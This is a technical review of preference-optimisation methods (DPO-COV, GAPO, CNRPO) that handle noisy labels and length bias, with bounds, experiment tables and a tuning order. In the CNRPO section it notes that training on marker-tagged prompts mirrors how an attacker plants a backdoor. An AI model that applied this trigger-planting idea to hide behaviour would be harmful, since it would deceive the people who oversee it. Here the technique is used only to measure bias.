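
The new term, averaged over the reference model's answers, rewards a larger KL(π_ref ‖ π). This pushes the model away from the reference, so the term can't be used to limit drift. It also has no lower bound, because the reference answer's log-probability can fall without limit. At η = 0.0005 this hardly matters in a short run, but a developer who raises η should monitor the KL divergence.

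### What Theorem 1 covers

Theorem 1 concerns the offline version. It measures a model by its average true reward, minus α times its average answer length, minus β times its KL divergence from the reference. With probability 1 − δ, the trained model falls short of the best possible score by at most

(G² + 1) · (3 + e^R) · √( (S + 5 · log(K/δ)) / N ).

Here N is the number of pairs, and rewards range from 0 to R. S is the sum of the absolute values of the true noise terms. G is smaller when the data cover the best model's answers well, and K is the number of reward functions needed to approximate all the candidates to within 1/N.

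This goes further than the theorem for R3M, which bounds errors in the reward and the noise terms but not the quality of the trained model. However, Theorem 1 requires λ to be at least σ(R), and this condition switches the noise terms off:

1. All rewards lie between 0 and R, so no two rewards differ by more than R.
2. The theorem considers only models whose margins equal such differences, so every margin m is at least −R.
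3. No pair's σ(−m) can therefore exceed σ(R), which is at most λ.
4. A noise term becomes positive only if σ(−m) exceeds λ, so every noise term is zero.

The guarantee effectively covers DPO with a length penalty and an imitation term, trained on partly wrong labels without any noise terms, so it gives no reason to think that noise terms help. The theorem for the online version has the same condition and limitation.

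The published λ of 0.7 satisfies the condition only if R is at most 0.85, which means annotators never prefer one answer over another more than 70% of the time. Chen and colleagues used λ = 0.1 for the comparison with the noise term alone. This value fails the condition for every R, because σ(R) is never below 0.5.

The theorem also prescribes a value for η:

η = 2 · √( S + 5 · log(K/δ) ) / ( √N · (3 + e^R) ).

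With 7,000 pairs (roughly the size of the training set in the experiments), R = 0.85 and δ = 0.05, this value is at least 0.017, even with perfect labels and only one candidate reward function. The experiments used a value about 35 times smaller.

The bound shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows, provided the total noise S grows no faster than log N. If a fixed share of the labels is wrong, S grows in proportion to N and the bound stops shrinking. For example, if a quarter of 7,000 labels are wrong and each wrong label has a true noise term of about 1, the bound is at least 2.7, while rewards range only from 0 to 0.85. The proof also assumes that the set of reward functions is convex, which is the assumption Huang and colleagues criticised in RPO.

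### Results on clean and flipped labels

Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Gemma for two passes over the Argilla-DPO-Mix-7K dataset. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They used the same β for every method and chose the other settings on held-out preference pairs rather than on the benchmark. They then repeated the training at the same settings with a random 25% of the labels flipped. The table gives length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 Preview on AlpacaEval 2 and average answer lengths, for which the paper gives no unit.

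| Method | Win rate, original labels | Length | Win rate, 25% flipped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO-COV | 7.61% | 700 | 6.50% | 746 |
| Length penalty alone | 7.30% | 706 | 6.38% | 747 |
| Noise term alone | 7.04% | 671 | 6.80% | 743 |
| Plain DPO | 6.29% | 709 | 6.03% | 742 |
| Imitation term alone | 5.50% | 711 | 5.92% | 746 |
| Reference model | 4.92% | 747 | 4.92% | 747 |

DPO-COV has the highest win rate on the original labels, but it leads plain DPO by only 1.3 points, or about 11 of the 805 prompts. The standard error of that difference is about 1.3 points if the two models' results are independent. If both models won on the same 5% of prompts, the standard error would be about 0.7 points, and the lead would still be just under two standard errors. DPO-COV leads the length penalty alone by 0.3 points, or two to three prompts. With 25% of labels flipped, the noise term alone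 beats DPO-COV by 0.3 points.

These estimates leave out variation between training runs, and the paper reports one result for each method. The win rate with the imitation term rose by 0.4 points after a quarter of the labels were flipped, which suggests that chance alone can produce gaps of this size.

The experiment could not show much about verbosity. With the original labels, plain DPO made answers 5% shorter than the reference model's, so there was no extra length to remove. The length penalty shortened them by less than 1% more. With flipped labels, all the trained models wrote answers within 1% of the reference model's length.

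It's also unclear which part of DPO-COV would be responsible for a real gain. The single-correction runs used different strengths from the full method, with λ at 0.1 instead of 0.7 and η at 0.005 instead of 0.0005. At λ = 0.1 and β = 0.05, a pair's weight falls below the cap only when the chosen response's log-ratio exceeds the rejected one's by at least 44, so nearly every pair probably kept the same weight throughout. A clearer test would remove one correction at a time from the full method and leave the other settings unchanged.

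In the online test, an 8-billion-parameter preference model labelled new pairs over three rounds, and each round also used half of the original data. DPO-COV reached 7.87%, the noise term alone 7.03% and plain DPO 6.58%. The length penalty alone (6.19%) and the sign-flipped third term alone (6.23%) were slightly below plain DPO. The gap between DPO-COV and DPO is almost the same as in the offline test, and about as uncertain.

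Chen and colleagues also tested the offline models on school mathematics (GSM8K), science questions (ARC) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). The accuracies (%) were:

| Method | GSM8K | ARC, easy | ARC, challenge | GPQA, main | GPQA, Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO-COV | 46.8 | 72.5 | 49.3 | 29.9 | 31.3 |
| Noise term alone | 46.3 | 72.1 | 47.4 | 27.7 | 29.3 |
| Length penalty alone | 44.5 | 72.3 | 46.2 | 25.2 | 29.3 |
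| Imitation term alone | 45.2 | 72.1 | 46.2 | 23.9 | 28.4 |
| Plain DPO | 45.3 | 71.9 | 46.5 | 26.1 | 34.9 |
| Reference model | 42.4 | 71.7 | 45.1 | 28.4 | 26.3 |

DPO-COV scored highest on four of the five tests, which is somewhat better evidence than the win rates. Plain DPO was ahead by 3.5 points on the fifth, GPQA Diamond. The standard errors are about 1.4 points on GSM8K and the harder ARC set, 2 on the main GPQA set and 3 on Diamond, so no single gap is convincing. All five scores come from the same trained model, so a lucky training run could have raised several of them.

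Comparing DPO-COV's answers directly with plain DPO's would have been more informative than reporting two win rates of around 7% against a much stronger model. Using a dataset on which plain DPO clearly lengthens answers would also have been more informative.

### When the errors depend on length

Random flips don't test how the corrections interact, because they are equally common for long and short answers. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, tested length-dependent flips as well. They trained Pythia-2.8B on the Anthropic HH dialogues and reversed labels in a way that favoured shorter answers. Their own method, GAPO (geometric anchor preference optimisation), starts from SimPO's average log-probability per token and has no reference model. Each update has four steps:

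1. Compute each pair's margin M, the chosen answer's average log-probability minus the rejected one's.
2. Move the model's weights a small distance in the direction that most reduces the batch's average margin.
3. Measure how far each pair's margin drops, which gives its gap Γ, then restore the weights.
4. Train on the pair with a weight proportional to σ(γ − βΓ), where γ is a fixed target.

Pairs whose margins drop sharply get less weight. With β = 2.5 and γ = 0.1, σ(γ − βΓ) is 0.52 for a pair with no gap and 0.29 for a pair with a gap of 0.4. The accuracies (%) on test pairs were:

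| Labels flipped | DPO, random flips | Dr. DPO, random flips | GAPO, random flips | DPO, length-dependent flips | Dr. DPO, length-dependent flips | GAPO, length-dependent flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.8 | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.8 |
| 10% | 62.3 | 65.4 | 65.6 | 51.7 | 62.1 | 63.3 |
| 20% | 62.9 | 64.2 | 64.9 | 54.3 | 49.2 | 58.3 |
| 30% | 58.5 | 62.7 | 62.8 | 54.3 | 48.3 | 56.6 |
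| 40% | 57.0 | 58.8 | 59.8 | 52.0 | 44.9 | 52.0 |

Flipping 20% of the labels at random lowered Dr. DPO's accuracy by two points, but the same share of length-dependent flips lowered it by 17 points, to below chance. This fits Dr. DPO's expected weakness against systematic errors.

GAPO did better, but it only ties with DPO at 40% flips, so the paper's statement that it "remains the strongest method" is not quite right. Its lead at 20% and 30% is about the same as its lead without flips. Its large lead at 10% may reflect an unlucky DPO run, because DPO scored lower there than at 20% and 30%. The comparison also leaves out SimPO. Averaging per token might account for some of GAPO's resistance to length-dependent errors.

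GAPO's weights are only weakly related to whether a label is wrong. For a small step, Γ is approximately the product of the step size, the size of the pair's gradient, and that gradient's alignment with the batch's average direction. A flipped pair should push against that average, which would make its gap smaller and its weight larger. But with 20% of labels flipped at random, flipped pairs ended the first pass with 17% less weight than clean ones. Among the fifth of pairs with the lowest weights, 30% were flipped, so most of the pairs that GAPO suppressed had correct labels.

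The gap may be more useful for limiting drift. Cho, Kim and Kim ranked pairs by Γ and trained a model with SimPO on only the 30% with the smallest gaps. The model had a KL divergence of 0.056 from its starting point, compared with 0.180 for a model trained on a random 30%, and the two were about equally accurate on held-out pairs.

On Mistral-7B with 20% of the preference labels flipped at random, GAPO had a length-controlled win rate of 27.8%, compared with 27.4% for Dr. DPO and 25.1% for SimPO. GAPO's lead over SimPO is better established on the original labels, where GAPO averaged 34.5% over three seeds against SimPO's 31.4%. Each GAPO step takes about twice as long as a SimPO step.

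The direction of the flips also matters for DPO-COV. A positive α corrects for labels that favour longer answers. Here the labels favoured shorter ones, so a length penalty would have made the error worse.

### Learning the length bias from examples

*One Goal, Many Challenges* (Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed penalty per token with a bias that the model learns. Its method, CNRPO (content-aware noise-resilient preference optimisation), needs an extra dataset in which many labels show the bias, such as pairs whose chosen answers are much longer. DPO first trains the model on these pairs with a special marker added to each prompt, so the model learns to write at length when the marker is present and, ideally, to behave normally without it. An attacker would plant a backdoor in the same way, but here the developer uses the technique to measure the bias.

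Let h be the log-probability of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. The main training stage then uses the ordinary DPO loss with the margin

m = γ · h(prompt) − β · h_ref(prompt) + ν · h(prompt with marker).

Setting γ = β and ν = 0 gives plain DPO. The last term, which training treats as a constant, has the same purpose as α · (|chosen| − |rejected|). If the biased version of the model strongly prefers the chosen answer, the bias explains part of the label and the model learns less from the pair. Unlike a length penalty, this approach also works for biases that token counts don't capture, such as a preference for harmful answers.

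The last term has no reference model to cancel ordinary differences in log-probability, which depend heavily on length. Suppose the chosen answer has a log-probability of −240 and the shorter rejected one −160, so that h is −80. At the published settings of γ = 0.2, β = 0.5 and ν = 0.45, and before the marker has any effect, the margin is 0.15 × (−80), or −12. The pair then gets almost full weight, and the same pair with its answers swapped would get almost none, which is the opposite of the correction's purpose. The marker would have to raise h by about 27 to bring this margin to zero, so a developer should check the margins before the main stage begins.

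Afzali and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on UltraFeedback with artificial length bias in 30% or 50% of the data. GPT-4 compared the answers to 150 prompts with those of a model that had no preference training.

| Method | Win rate, 30% biased | Tokens | Win rate, 50% biased | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 36.2% | 407 | 35.5% | 418 |
| IPO | 45.2% | 372 | 43.3% | 426 |
| Robust DPO | 57.0% | 450 | 58.3% | 472 |
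| Conservative DPO | 33.5% | 366 | 29.4% | 361 |
| CNRPO | 48.9% | 363 | 46.2% | 352 |

CNRPO beat plain DPO by 11 to 13 points, about twice the standard error of the difference, and its answers were shorter. Robust DPO won even more often, but its answers were 24% to 34% longer than CNRPO's. The judging did not control for length, so we can't tell from the table which of the two wrote better answers. The extra length is consistent with the earlier calculation that correcting for random flips also strengthens any preference for length in the labels.

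The result for conservative DPO may not be fair. The formula printed in the paper gives the larger weight to the reversed label, and a model trained that way would learn to prefer the rejected answers. The formula could be a misprint, but if the model was trained with it, that would explain the low win rate and short answers.

In a test with two biases at once, CNRPO's answers averaged 324 tokens, compared with 358 to 396 for the other methods, and had the lowest harmfulness score. These tests suit CNRPO because Afzali and colleagues built its extra datasets with the same kinds of bias that they added to the training data. They acknowledge that a developer who doesn't know which biases the labels contain can't build such a dataset.

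### An order for switching corrections on

The starting point should be plain DPO with a fixed β, several seeds and early checkpoints, because a correction can do harm when there is little to correct, as both robust methods did in Kim and colleagues' health task. Changes that are useful separately also don't always give larger gains together. *RainbowPO* (2024), which combines several changes to DPO in one objective, found gains from length normalisation, mixing the reference policy and a prompt-dependent scaling factor. Rejection sampling and a term called home advantage added nothing, alone or in combination.

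1. **Length.** The audit gives a starting value for α, and its effect is easy to see in the answers. This step comes before the noise term, which would otherwise judge labels by margins that include the model's preference for length. If the audit finds no preference for length after accounting for quality, α should stay at zero.
2. **Noise.** A developer can choose λ from the margins of the previous run. If the audit suggests that 10% of labels are wrong, and the lowest 10% of margins are below −0.4, then λ = σ(0.4), or 0.60, would flag about that share. The length measurements need repeating afterwards, because correcting the labels can strengthen a length preference. For errors that depend on length, separate flip rates or new labels are safer than a general noise term.
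3. **Imitation.** This term comes last because it also raises the probability of wrongly chosen answers. It is worth trying only if the chosen answers' log-ratio falls quickly while the win rate stalls or drops.
4. **Reference strength.** Changing β earlier would alter how far the model must move before a noise term switches on, and how strongly α shortens answers. After a change in β, the developer should check the other settings again.

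Afzali and colleagues recommend a similar order for tuning CNRPO. They start with β at about 0.5 and ν at about a tenth of β, raise ν gradually while watching both the bias and overall performance, and adjust β last. For the strong length bias in their data, ν had to reach about 0.9 times β.

| Setting | Sign that it is inactive | Sign that it is too strong |
|---|---|---|
| Length penalty α | Answers are as long as plain DPO's at the same training step | The model misorders more trusted pairs in which the longer answer is better |
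| Noise penalty λ | No margin falls below log(1/λ − 1) | The share of flagged pairs is far above the audited flip rate, or trusted labels show that flagged pairs are no more often wrong than others |
| Imitation weight η | η is below 1% of the average gradient weight throughout, and the chosen answers' log-ratio falls as before | η exceeds the average gradient weight for most of the run, and accuracy on trusted pairs stops improving |
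| Reference strength β | KL divergence and win rate follow the same path as before the change | KL divergence stays near zero and the win rate barely rises above the reference model's |

With the published DPO-COV settings, the imitation weight starts at 0.1% of the average gradient weight, so it would count as inactive for most of a short run. Logging the share of pairs with a positive noise term would show whether λ = 0.7 had any effect.

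The developer should keep each new correction only if it improves the length-controlled win rate by more than two standard errors in a paired comparison, or fixes its intended fault without lowering the win rate. Once all three corrections are in the loss, the developer should also remove each one in turn, since a later correction can make an earlier one unnecessary. Including the earlier runs, this takes six combinations, or 18 training runs with three seeds each.
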